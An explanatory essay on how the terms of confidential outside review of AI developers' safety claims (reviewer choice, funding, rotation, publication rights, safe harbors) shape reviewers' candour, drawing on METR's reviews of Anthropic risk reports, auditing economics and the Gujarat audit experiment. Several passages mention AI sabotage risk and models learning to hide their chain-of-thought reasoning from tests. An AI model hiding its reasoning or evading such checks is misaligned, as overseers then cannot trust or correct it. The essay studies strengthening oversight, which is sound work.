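# How selection, funding and publication terms affect confidential AI safety critique

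## Confidential safety critique and five ways to protect it

Confidential safety critique is the review of an AI developer's safety claims, tests or research plans by outsiders who see non-public material and have promised to keep it secret. The reviewer can be a nonprofit, a commercial firm, a government institute or a single expert. The developer, meaning the company or research group that builds the AI system, usually decides whether to have a review, picks the reviewer and sets the terms, and sometimes it also pays. Accountants, factory inspectors and drug researchers have long worked under similar terms, and their fields have tried various ways to keep reviewers willing to criticize. Five of these could carry over to AI: letting someone else assign the reviewer, pooling or escrowing the fee, rotating reviewers, guaranteeing a right to publish, and shielding good-faith testers from lawsuits.

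### What reviewers see, and why it stays secret

Much of the work concerns risk reports, in which a developer argues that a model is safe enough to use or release. Reviewers also run safety tests, which try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, often before the public can use it. They can review research plans too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reviewers try to break new alignment techniques (methods meant to make a model act as its makers intend) before the developer relies on them.

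In August 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sent a draft risk report to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic argued in the draft that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of "sabotage", meaning actions the model takes on its own that help bring about a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that its staff received the unredacted draft, a critique of it by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and answers to questions in writing and on calls. Later reviews followed the same pattern. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had five passages that Anthropic had cut from its public text and answers to more than two dozen questions.

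Developers have real reasons for secrecy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that they use some systems only inside the company, and that they withhold certain details, such as how a model might help someone build a biological weapon, because publishing them would help people who want to cause harm. Training methods and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are valuable trade secrets. Privacy law and export controls restrict some other information. In the 2025 case, Anthropic cut technical details of how it filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR read the cut passages and judged the cuts justified on balance.

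Sceptical readers of a confidential review mostly can't redo its reasoning, as they could with a published paper, so they have to ask who the reviewer was and what the reviewer stood to lose by giving an unfavourable verdict.

### Four points where criticism can soften

A developer can soften criticism at four points without anyone having to lie. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into expert bias to argue that experts' interests and loyalties can unconsciously shape which evidence they notice and pursue, and how they present it.

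The first step is choosing a reviewer, and a manager will want someone competent, discreet and easy to work with. These criteria are sensible, but they also favour people who already think about risk the way the company does. The small size of the field adds to the problem. Kalkar and colleagues describe a pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff, with shared social circles and similar schools of thought.

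Payment and the prospect of being invited back can also influence a reviewer. A flat fee that doesn't depend on the verdict helps, but Brundage and colleagues note that a reviewer may still suspect that future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding. This applies to unpaid reviewers too. For example, an organisation that exists only to test unreleased models has a lot to lose if developers stop providing them.

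Limits on access are harder to notice from outside, because a fully independent reviewer can still see too little. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Training that punishes suspicious-looking reasoning can teach a model to hide it. Anthropic first indicated that such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake, but without the follow-up question METR would have based its assessment on it. METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, and had completed one interview by the time of writing.

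Finally, METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its text to Anthropic before publication. METR reported that Anthropic changed nothing, but it described only an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information and leave the conclusions alone. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. METR explained that Anthropic had addressed many of its points, which is what a good review should achieve. But outsiders who see only the final text can't tell whether an issue was fixed or the criticism was softened, so they have to rely on METR's account.

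### A checkable meaning for "adversarial"

An adversarial reviewer, in the sense used in safety work, tries to find serious faults and reports them even when the developer would prefer otherwise. It needn't involve hostility. To compare arrangements, though, one needs something that can in principle be counted, and a product of three probabilities does the job:

adversarial strength = P(found) × P(reported, once found) × P(reaches someone who can act, once reported)

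METR's grading scale has a workable threshold for "serious". An issue is critical on that scale if the disagreement would probably change the main conclusion.

Because the terms multiply, improving the weakest one helps most. In an invented example, a reviewer finds 70 percent of serious faults and reports 90 percent of those, and half of the reports reach someone who can act. About 32 percent of serious faults therefore reach such a person. Better testing that raises the finding rate to 80 percent would bring this to 36 percent. Opening a channel that raises the share of reports that get through from 50 to 80 percent would bring it to about 50 percent.

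Who counts as "someone who can act" depends on the fault. Telling the developer is enough if it wants to fix the problem. Otherwise, the finding has to reach someone beyond management, and Charnock and colleagues name a board of directors or a government body as possible destinations. Customers and the public can sometimes act as well.

Each term can be tested in a different way. To test finding, someone can plant faults. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work so that the evaluators don't know which cases are real, an approach modeled on proficiency testing in forensic laboratories. To test reporting, a second team can do a back-check, independently repeating part of the review and comparing its results with what the first team wrote. To test reaching, someone can track the document and see who read it.

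A reviewer who flags everything gets a perfect score on this measure of finding and reporting problems, so any comparison must also include the rate of false alarms.

### The five arrangements

An assigned reviewer is chosen by a third party, or by lottery from a list of qualified people. Kalkar and colleagues describe a version in which a fund administrator, governed separately from developers and reviewers, runs the selection through a committee whose members serve fixed terms. The developer can't choose the reviewer, but it may object to an assignment because of a documented conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could take on some of this role. It may already request an outside review of the company's risk report, though thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

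Pooled funding puts money from several payers into one fund, so that no developer pays its own reviewer. In Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the law requires developers to contribute, and the administrator pays for completed stages of work, with no bonus for a clean verdict or a long list of failures. Escrowed funding is a more modest change. One developer deposits the fee with a third party, such as a law firm, before the review starts, and the third party releases it when the review is delivered, whatever the findings. The reviewer then need not fear losing the fee over critical findings, but may still hope that favourable ones will lead to more paid work.

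Under rotation, the reviewer has to change after a fixed term. For example, a rule might let one organisation review a developer's risk reports three times in a row and then require a successor. This reduces the influence of repeat invitations, since a reviewer who can't come back has less reason to please the developer. Rotation also loses the knowledge a reviewer has built up, and the 2025 review shows why that loss is hard to judge. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing misaligned reasoning that the tests would miss, but considered this unlikely, partly because of its experience with previous models. A newcomer would lack that experience, but might also be less easily reassured.

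A publication right is a contractual right to publish conclusions without the developer's approval, apart from agreed redactions (the removal of specified confidential passages). Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow power to redact sensitive material, leave editorial control with the reviewer, and have the reviewer state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. They also mention exit clauses that let a developer withdraw before findings are published. Such a clause would largely defeat the publication right.

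Safe harbors protect people who test in good faith. A legal safe harbor is a promise or law that shields them from lawsuits, and a technical one shields them from losing their accounts. Researchers proposed both for AI companies in 2024. Brundage and colleagues favour targeted safe harbors that apply only to auditors who follow established best practices. With a safe harbor, the developer no longer chooses who tests its systems, because protected testers need no invitation. Testers also have less to fear from publishing, but they gain no access to confidential files.

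| Arrangement | Point it acts on | Term it should raise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewer | Choice | Finding and reporting | Thin access; a shared outlook across the whole pool |
| Pooled or escrowed funding | Money | Reporting | With escrow, the hope of repeat work |
| Rotation | Repeat invitations | Reporting | Lost familiarity; who picks the successor |
| Publication right | Publication | Reaching | Faults the reviewer never saw |
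| Safe harbor | Choice, and partly publication | Finding, by uninvited testers | All non-public material |

None of the five protections directly controls what the developer shows reviewers. An assigned, independently paid reviewer with full publishing rights can still receive very few documents. The best available remedy concerns what reviewers can publish. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a developer can't pass a review by withholding documents. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

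### Why developers want to choose

Developers have a reasonable case for picking their own reviewers, partly because few people can do the work. Many of the experts hold shares in AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues concede that excluding all of them could leave too small a pool. Choosing reviewers by lottery would make little difference if only three organisations were eligible.

Leaks also do harm, and no contract can undo some of them. A reviewer who spends weeks around engineers learns how they approach problems, as well as what is in the files, and may later work for a competitor. Giving the inspected party a say in who inspects it has precedent. States must consent to the individual inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency designates, and Charnock and colleagues note that this is partly to protect industrial secrets.

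The remaining argument is that staff may tell a trusted reviewer things that never reach a formal document. Charnock and colleagues expect that employees will sometimes disclose more in informal conversation with on-site reviewers, including worries they haven't raised with management. But they acknowledge that employees may instead censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the reviewers can't see.

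Scarcity and leaks seem to justify a vetted list, a cooling-off period before a reviewer joins a competitor, and a right to object for stated reasons. They don't show that the developer should choose freely from the list, though developers might want that. Candour is harder to assess because it depends on whether staff trust the reviewer to protect them, and they could trust a reviewer picked by management either more or less than one picked by someone else.

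Most reviews are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its assigned reviewer can decline to be reviewed at all, and then no outside reviewer will find anything. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern that voluntary assessments expose participating companies to legal and reputational risks that other companies avoid. Assigning reviewers probably requires the backing of a law, a large customer or an agreement among developers.

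### Carrying evidence over from other fields

Most of the evidence on these arrangements comes from outside AI, and some of it will transfer badly. Three questions help to sort it.

If assigned auditors issue more bad verdicts than chosen ones, they may be catching more real faults, or they may simply be harsher. Counting bad verdicts can't show which is true, so the verdicts need to be checked against the truth, either by a back-check or, sometimes, by a later disaster.

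It can be hard for a study to isolate the effect of one reform, because several tend to be introduced together, often after a scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which the US Congress passed after the collapse of Enron, created a new overseer for the auditors of public companies, made those companies fund it through fees, and barred auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. If audits improved afterwards, a before-and-after comparison can't show which of these changes was responsible, or whether the scandal alone had scared people into behaving better.

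Some questions in a safety review can be settled by checking again, as when a second inspector returns to a factory chimney and takes another reading. Whether Anthropic's training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought was a question of fact, and a search of the company's records could change the answer. METR's main disagreement with the same report was a matter of judgement, about whether Opus 4 could carry on misaligned reasoning without any of it becoming obvious in the tests. Two honest experts can read the same file and differ on that, and repeating the review won't show who was right. Results from fields that measure things therefore apply fairly well to whether a reviewer reports accurately what the records contain, but much less well to how hard a reviewer challenges a doubtful argument. The closest equivalent to a repeatable measurement for such judgements is a known flaw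 planted in the material, so a small laboratory study with a planted flaw can be worth more than a large field study of opinions that nobody could check.

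## Models and laboratory experiments on biased reviewers

In economists' standard account, a competent auditor might find a problem and keep quiet about it because auditors can lose clients by reporting honestly. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the probability, in the market's view, that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring audit quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. The formula for adversarial strength begins with the same two steps, finding and reporting.

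### When silence pays

A little algebra turns this into a condition under which a reviewer stays silent. Suppose the reviewer has found a serious fault. Let V be the present value of what it would earn from all future work with this developer, beyond what it would earn from its next best option. Even without a harsh report, the developer may end the relationship with probability p, because budgets and plans change. A harsh report raises that probability to p + q. Let G be the total value, in money, of the benefits of candour, which are a better name with other clients, less risk of blame if the fault comes out later, and a clear conscience.

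By staying silent the reviewer can expect (1 − p) × V. By speaking up it can expect (1 − p − q) × V + G. The p cancels, so silence is worth more when

q × V > G

In an invented example, the work is worth $200,000 a year to the reviewer, and a discount factor of 0.9 makes a dollar next year worth 90 cents today. If the relationship could continue indefinitely, V is $200,000 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …), or $1.8 million. With q at 0.3, the expected cost of candour is $540,000.

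If a rotation rule leaves the reviewer only two more years, V falls to $342,000 and the expected cost of candour falls to about $103,000. In the last year of the term that cost is zero, unless the reviewer hopes for a job or consulting work from the developer afterwards. Assignment by lot lowers q instead. If a draw decides who does next year's review, an annoyed developer has little influence over the result, so q is near zero and the size of V hardly matters.

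G depends partly on the chance that someone learns the reviewer kept quiet. If that chance is 5 percent and exposure would cost the reviewer $4 million, the risk adds $200,000 to G. That would be enough to make the reviewer with two years left speak up, but not the one with an open-ended relationship. Confidentiality makes exposure less likely, which weakens one of the main reasons for candour.

DeAngelo's account led her to predict that large audit firms would report more reliably, because they have many other clients who might leave if they learned that the firm had covered for one of them. Lennox (1999), in *Are large auditors more accurate than small auditors?*, found that large auditors' reports were more accurate and gave better signals of financial distress, after controlling for differences between their clients. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that, among potentially distressed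 companies, larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern report, a formal warning that the company may not survive. If auditors cared only about future income, they would go easy on their biggest clients. The paper's explanation is that they were protecting their reputations. That makes sense for public companies, because the collapse of a big one attracts wide attention. A flaw in an AI company's internal research plan may never become public, so concern for reputation could be a much weaker safeguard there.

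A reviewer may soften its criticism even when the developer would never retaliate. Some developers want to hear about faults, and for them q may be zero or even negative. But a reviewer acts on the q it expects, and it can't learn the actual value without delivering a harsh report. A developer that wouldn't retaliate therefore has its own reason to fix the terms of future work in advance.

### Access works like pay

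The same condition can be used to estimate what an unpaid reviewer stands to lose. For a nonprofit, V might consist of data for its papers, attention from donors, and recruits who want to work with the newest systems. If access is worth $150,000 a year to the nonprofit, then on the same assumptions V is $1.35 million and the expected cost of candour is $405,000. Turning down the fee therefore removes the visible conflict of interest but leaves most of the incentive against candour.

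| Invented case | V | q | Expected cost of candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid, open-ended relationship | $1.8 million | 0.3 | $540,000 |
| Paid, two more years under rotation | $342,000 | 0.3 | about $103,000 |
| Paid, assignment by lot each year | $1.8 million | near 0 | near 0 |
| Unpaid, access worth $150,000 a year | $1.35 million | 0.3 | $405,000 |

If the developer can also withhold the current fee, F, a reviewer does better by staying silent when r × F + q × V > G, where r is the added chance of losing that fee after a harsh report. Escrow sets r to zero but leaves q × V unchanged. Pooled funding also removes the developer's control over future fees, but the developer still controls future access unless a law or contract guarantees it. For organisations that depend on access, a guarantee that survives a harsh report could reduce the incentive to stay silent more than any change in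 who pays them.

### Lenient reviewers without any pressure

A developer can also get lenient reviews without anyone feeling pressure. Suppose leniency among qualified reviewers follows a normal distribution, and the developer picks the most lenient of five candidates. On average, that person is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and a reviewer at that point is more lenient than about 88 percent of the pool. With ten candidates, the average rises to 1.54 standard deviations.

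Choosing the most lenient reviewer can have a large effect on findings, even when every candidate is honest. If 80 percent of reviewers would report a fault, the most lenient of five candidates will report it only if all five would. The chance of that is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent.

Managers can't rank candidates that precisely. If what they can observe correlates with true leniency at 0.5, the average tilt halves to 0.58 standard deviations. Managers can still draw on past reports, public statements and mutual acquaintances, which may be fairly good clues in a field as small and closely connected as the one Kalkar and colleagues describe.

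A lottery removes this tilt completely, because the average winner is an average member of the pool, but it doesn't correct a bias that the whole pool shares. If everyone in the pool is one standard deviation too lenient, the average winner is too. Only a different pool would help, so the power to decide who qualifies is about as important as the draw.

### Shopping for verdicts and paying for both sides

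A developer could choose among finished reviews instead of among reviewers. Skreta and Veldkamp modelled this for credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). In their model, each agency gives an honest, unbiased estimate, but the issuer of a security can look at several ratings and publish only the best. Ratings of complex securities differ, so the published rating tends to be too high. The issuer gains little from shopping for ratings when a security is simple, because the ratings agree. More competition between agencies makes the upward bias worse, because the issuer has more ratings to choose from.

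Safety judgements on which honest experts disagree are more like ratings of complex securities than of simple ones. A developer that can commission three reviews and publish one will tend to look safer than it is, and a right to withdraw before publication has a similar effect. One remedy is to announce each review before it begins, so that readers can ask about any that are never published.

Another response to one-sided evidence is to pay someone to argue the other side. Dewatripont and Tirole made the case for this in *Advocates* (1999). In their model, a single investigator looks for reasons both for and against a change, and is rewarded based only on the final decision. Strong evidence on both sides cancels out and leads to the same decision as no evidence, so an investigator who has found something on one side has little reason to search the other. Two advocates, each of whom gains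 when the decision goes their way, both have a reason to search. But each may hide evidence that hurts their own case.

AI developers already employ people to argue that their models are safe. By this reasoning, an outside reviewer should argue the opposite, earn more for proving serious faults, and leave the decision to someone else. Kalkar and colleagues rule out such bonuses, and the risk of false alarms is a good reason to. A possible compromise is to pay extra only for faults that a back-check confirms. Someone who has argued for neither side would still have to make the decision, because people who have argued for one side may be unable to stop favoring it.

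### What advocates privately believe

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, ran three experiments on whether people can set such a role aside. The first involved 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The company's auditors approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the investor's auditors.

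The gap is modest, but it came from only a sentence or two about an imaginary client, with no money at stake and nobody to answer to. The auditors also had reasons to be wary of bias. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's former auditor, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

The experiment shows that the identity of the client affected the verdict, but it can't show which group judged better, because the cases had no clear answer. Years of experience made no difference, and it made no measurable difference whether auditors worked out their own figure before or after seeing the company's. The second result is discouraging for safety reviewers, who often start from the developer's draft and might hope to protect themselves by forming a view first.

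For the second experiment, the researchers put 112 students and members of the public into groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each. The buyer and seller bargained over a company that a panel of eight professors had valued at $14 million. After advising their own side, each agent gave the experimenters a private valuation and earned $3 if it was within $3 million of the panel's. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's valuation.

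The results on pay are somewhat at odds with those from the silence condition. Some agents received a flat $9, some shared in their client's gains, and some could hope for up to $10 of future business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to agents' private valuations, and even those on a flat fee favoured their own side. With fewer than 20 agents per type of pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, it suggests that working for someone can bias a person's judgement even when they gain nothing from the bias.

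Pay did affect what agents told their clients. Agents hoping for future business were less likely to endorse the client's valuation outright (17 percent did, compared with about half of the others), but about two thirds of the changes they suggested pushed it further in the client's favour. A count of objections would therefore have made these agents seem more critical of their clients than the others.

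In the third experiment, again with 112 participants, every agent received a flat fee and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. The private valuations again split, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients leaned towards them by an average of $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for agents who did, but the difference could be due to chance.

If these results carry over to safety work, the silence condition covers only part of the problem, because it describes a reviewer who knows about a fault and decides whether to report it. A reviewer who has come to see things the developer's way may never recognise the fault, and larger penalties for silence won't help, because this reviewer isn't knowingly withholding anything. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral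 seduction" for how conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their knowing it.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the second and third experiments. The agents had already taken a side in public and may have wanted their private answers to match. A safety reviewer who has never argued for the developer might be less affected. This explanation doesn't apply to the first experiment, where the client's identity alone made the difference. That counts in favour of assignment over escrow, since a reviewer whose fee is held in escrow still works for the developer. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, later tested assignment on practising environmental auditors.

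### Telling readers about the conflict

Disclosing the conflict and leaving it in place would be cheaper than any of the five arrangements, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, details their experiment, in which 147 undergraduates played a game where "estimators" guessed the value of six jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. They also had a written suggestion from an "advisor", who had examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisors also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The jars held $18.16 on average.

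| | Advisor gains from accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus advisor's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice than those who didn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, but the suggestions had gone up by $4. Cain offers two explanations. Advisors may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (moral licensing). *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms and again found that disclosure can lead to more biased advice.

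Coin jars are hard to judge, and the students tended to underestimate their value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the true value. Cain's dissertation also describes an experiment designed to avoid this problem, with 261 people and real house prices. Each estimator kept the same advisor for four rounds. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Conflicted advisors suggested $236,137 on average when nobody disclosed the conflict, and $255,394 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand. A direct replication found the same effect on advice, but little or no effect on estimators' accuracy.

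Later experiments found conditions under which disclosure helps. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, first repeated the original result with 97 advisors, who told a partner how many dots in a large grid were filled in. When advisors couldn't avoid the conflict, they overstated the number by an average of 92 dots with disclosure and 29 without. A new group of 101 advisors then chose between a payment scheme with a conflict and one without. Of those who wouldn't have to disclose their choice, 63 percent took the conflicted scheme, compared with 33 percent of those who knew they would. Advisors overstated the number by an average of 62 dots without disclosure and 8 with it, and 35 percent of partners got the number right with disclosure, compared with 14 percent without.

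This result could matter for AI reviewers because it concerns the decision about which terms to accept. A reviewer that knows from the start that it must publish its fee, its access terms and the developer's power over its text may refuse the worst terms, but it has to be able to refuse. Where only one company can give access to a model, the reviewer must often choose between access with a conflict of interest and no access, which is closer to the situation in which disclosure backfired.

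Professional norms may also change the effect of disclosure. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically reduced bias among working financial and medical advisors, whose professional norms often call for putting clients first. Among people playing the role of advisor, it tended to increase bias in financial advice and reduce it in medical advice. Sah's explanation is that disclosure reminds advisors of what they believe the norm is in their setting.

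Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, dispute most of the results that favour disclosure. Cain co-authored the original experiments and so has a stake in the argument, but the objection is serious. In several of the favourable studies, bad advice was plainly a lie. Koch and Schmidt gave advisors a narrow range for the true value, so an advisor who went outside it was soon caught. Church and Kuang let listeners impose penalties that hit every dishonest advisor. In the original experiments, the range was wide enough that an advisor could have given bad advice in good faith. Cain and Banker argue that most real conflicts are like this, with people leaning one way on questions that have no clear answer.

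If they are right, disclosure in safety reviews should reduce misreported test scores, which someone with the records can expose, more than it reduces generous judgements of a weak argument. Sah's results with professionals suggest the opposite, although Cain and Banker say that her experiments, too, are mainly about deliberate lying.

Competition among reviewers is not an obvious substitute for mandatory disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment and argue that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisors have to compete for clients. Those clients wanted to know what the jar was worth, but a developer that wants a clean report before a product launch may reward a reputation for leniency instead of accuracy.

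Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people more likely to follow biased advice. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants chose between two lotteries, one of them clearly worse, while an advisor stood to gain if they picked the worse one. When the advisor disclosed this, 81 percent followed the bad advice, compared with 52 percent when the advisor did not. Participants trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but they felt uncomfortable about depriving the advisor of the reward. In a further experiment, participants could change their minds after the advisor had left, and the share following the advice fell from 88 to 50 percent.

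People who read a published safety review don't face this kind of pressure, but the reviewer might. A developer's engineers are advisors with an obvious conflict of interest when they explain why their own tests are sound, and a reviewer who meets them in person may not want to seem to doubt them. The reviewer can easily wait and reach a verdict in private, which may well help.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

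Organisations that want criticism sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the plan whatever they think of it. In *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), Schwenk pooled the results of earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they heard only an expert's recommendation. A related method, in which the critic must also propose a rival plan, had no clear advantage over an expert's recommendation alone.

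Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared appointed critics with sincere ones in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Some participants faced a person who sincerely held a minority view, and others faced a devil's advocate whom the experimenters had asked to argue for it. The researchers also varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's own opinion. People who faced the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than people who faced any version of the devil's advocate.

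These findings are compatible, since Schwenk compared an appointed critic with no critic, and Nemeth and colleagues compared an appointed critic with a real one. Both measured how criticism affects the people who hear it, not how many faults the critic finds. A reviewer told to attack a safety argument may find as many faults in it as a true sceptic would. The difference is more likely to appear afterwards, when the developer's staff decide how seriously to take the result.

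For this reason a review panel might include someone who doubted the developer's methods before being hired. Developers are unlikely to pick such a person, and a lottery can pick one only if the list of candidates includes some. Sincere sceptics can also be wrong, so they need the same check for false alarms as other reviewers.

### From coin jars to safety reviews

Laboratory experiments are good at showing causes. When researchers randomly assign auditors to work for the company or the investor, a difference in the auditors' verdicts can't come from the company having picked lenient people. When advisers estimate the coins in a jar, researchers know the correct answer and can measure exactly how wrong the advice was. Field studies rarely have both random assignment and a known correct answer.

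The experiments are much less good at showing how large an effect would be in practice. Most lasted about an hour, with a few dollars at stake, and many of the participants were students who had just learned what their role was. A safety reviewer may spend weeks on a report, discuss it with colleagues, and worry about its reputation for years. Moore and colleagues concede that none of their participants faced punishment for fraud, and that this may be the most serious threat to applying their results elsewhere. But real reviewers can have friends at the company and years of income at stake, which an experiment with a $9 fee cannot reproduce. The bias in practice could therefore be larger or smaller than in the laboratory.

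There is less evidence on experts, but it doesn't suggest that they are immune to bias. The auditors in the first experiment by Moore and colleagues had an average of five years' experience and still favoured the client. Sah's professional advisors responded to disclosure better than amateurs did, which suggests that training or professional norms can change how people handle a conflict of interest. AI safety reviewers don't yet have a long-settled professional code, so it is hard to say which group they resemble.

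For a more direct test, researchers could plant a serious flaw in a realistic safety report and give it to qualified reviewers, randomly assigning each to believe that either the developer or an independent body had hired them. The researchers would count how many reviewers found the flaw, how many reported it in writing, and how many wrongly criticized sound passages. If 70 percent of the independent body's reviewers and 50 percent of the developer's reported the flaw, the study would, by a standard calculation, need about 190 reviewers to detect the difference reliably, which may be more qualified people than anyone could recruit. Having each reviewer read several reports, some for the developer and some for the independent body, would considerably reduce that number.

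## Experiments with reviewers who were assigned, not chosen

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers randomly assigned auditors to factories and then checked the auditors' reports against a second measurement. The experiment avoids the main weaknesses of the laboratory studies because it ran for two years and used professional auditors whose own income was at stake.

### A market for clean reports

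The audits go back to 1995, when farmers sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the experiment, describes how the Gujarat High Court responded by ordering heavily polluting plants to have outside audits. Each plant hires a private audit firm, which visits three times a year for about a day each time, samples the plant's air and water, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

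*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) lists several safeguards in the original rules. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years, no team may audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator can bar auditors who file false reports.

But the plant still chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. At that price many auditors can't have taken all the samples. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers beforehand that the reports were unreliable, so the three-year limit evidently hadn't fixed the problem.

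### A different system for half the plants

Just before the 2009 audit season, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system. After they removed plants that turned out to be ineligible, 233 remained under the new system and 240 under the old one.

The researchers assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random. They paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit. Technical staff from engineering colleges, which aren't allowed to audit plants of this kind, also repeated a random 20 percent of the readings. The auditors knew about these back-checks but not when or where they would happen. Half of the back-checks took place within ten days of the auditor's visit.

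In the second year the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. They calculated how far each auditor's readings were from the back-checks, averaged over several pollutants. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

Late that year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors at those plants did not know this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay.

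### What the back-checks found

The two systems produced very different reports, as a comparison from the last audit season shows.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | about 56% | about 62% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and back-checks | 0.30 standard deviations too low | about 0.09 too low |
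| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 29 percentage points more readings as legal than the back-checks supported. The new system cut this excess to about 5 points.

For biochemical oxygen demand, which measures how much oxygen microbes use up in waste water, the average gap of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit of 30. One standard deviation in the back-checks was 203 milligrams per litre.

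Under the old system, nearly three quarters of auditors' reports on particulates (soot and dust from the boilers) fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The back-checks did not cluster there, as they would have if plants had been adjusting their equipment to come in just under the limit. Auditors who invented a reading seem to have picked one that would pass without attracting attention. Some continued to do this under the new system, where 39 percent of reports still fell in that range, compared with 14 percent of back-checks.

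Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that ran the project, reports a 28 percent reduction in air and water pollution. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give reasons to think those readings were real.

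The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because of how the regulator used its powers. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70 percent of cases where an inspection found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where pollution was below one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour where they reached someone likely to act on them, which is the third term in the formula for adversarial strength.

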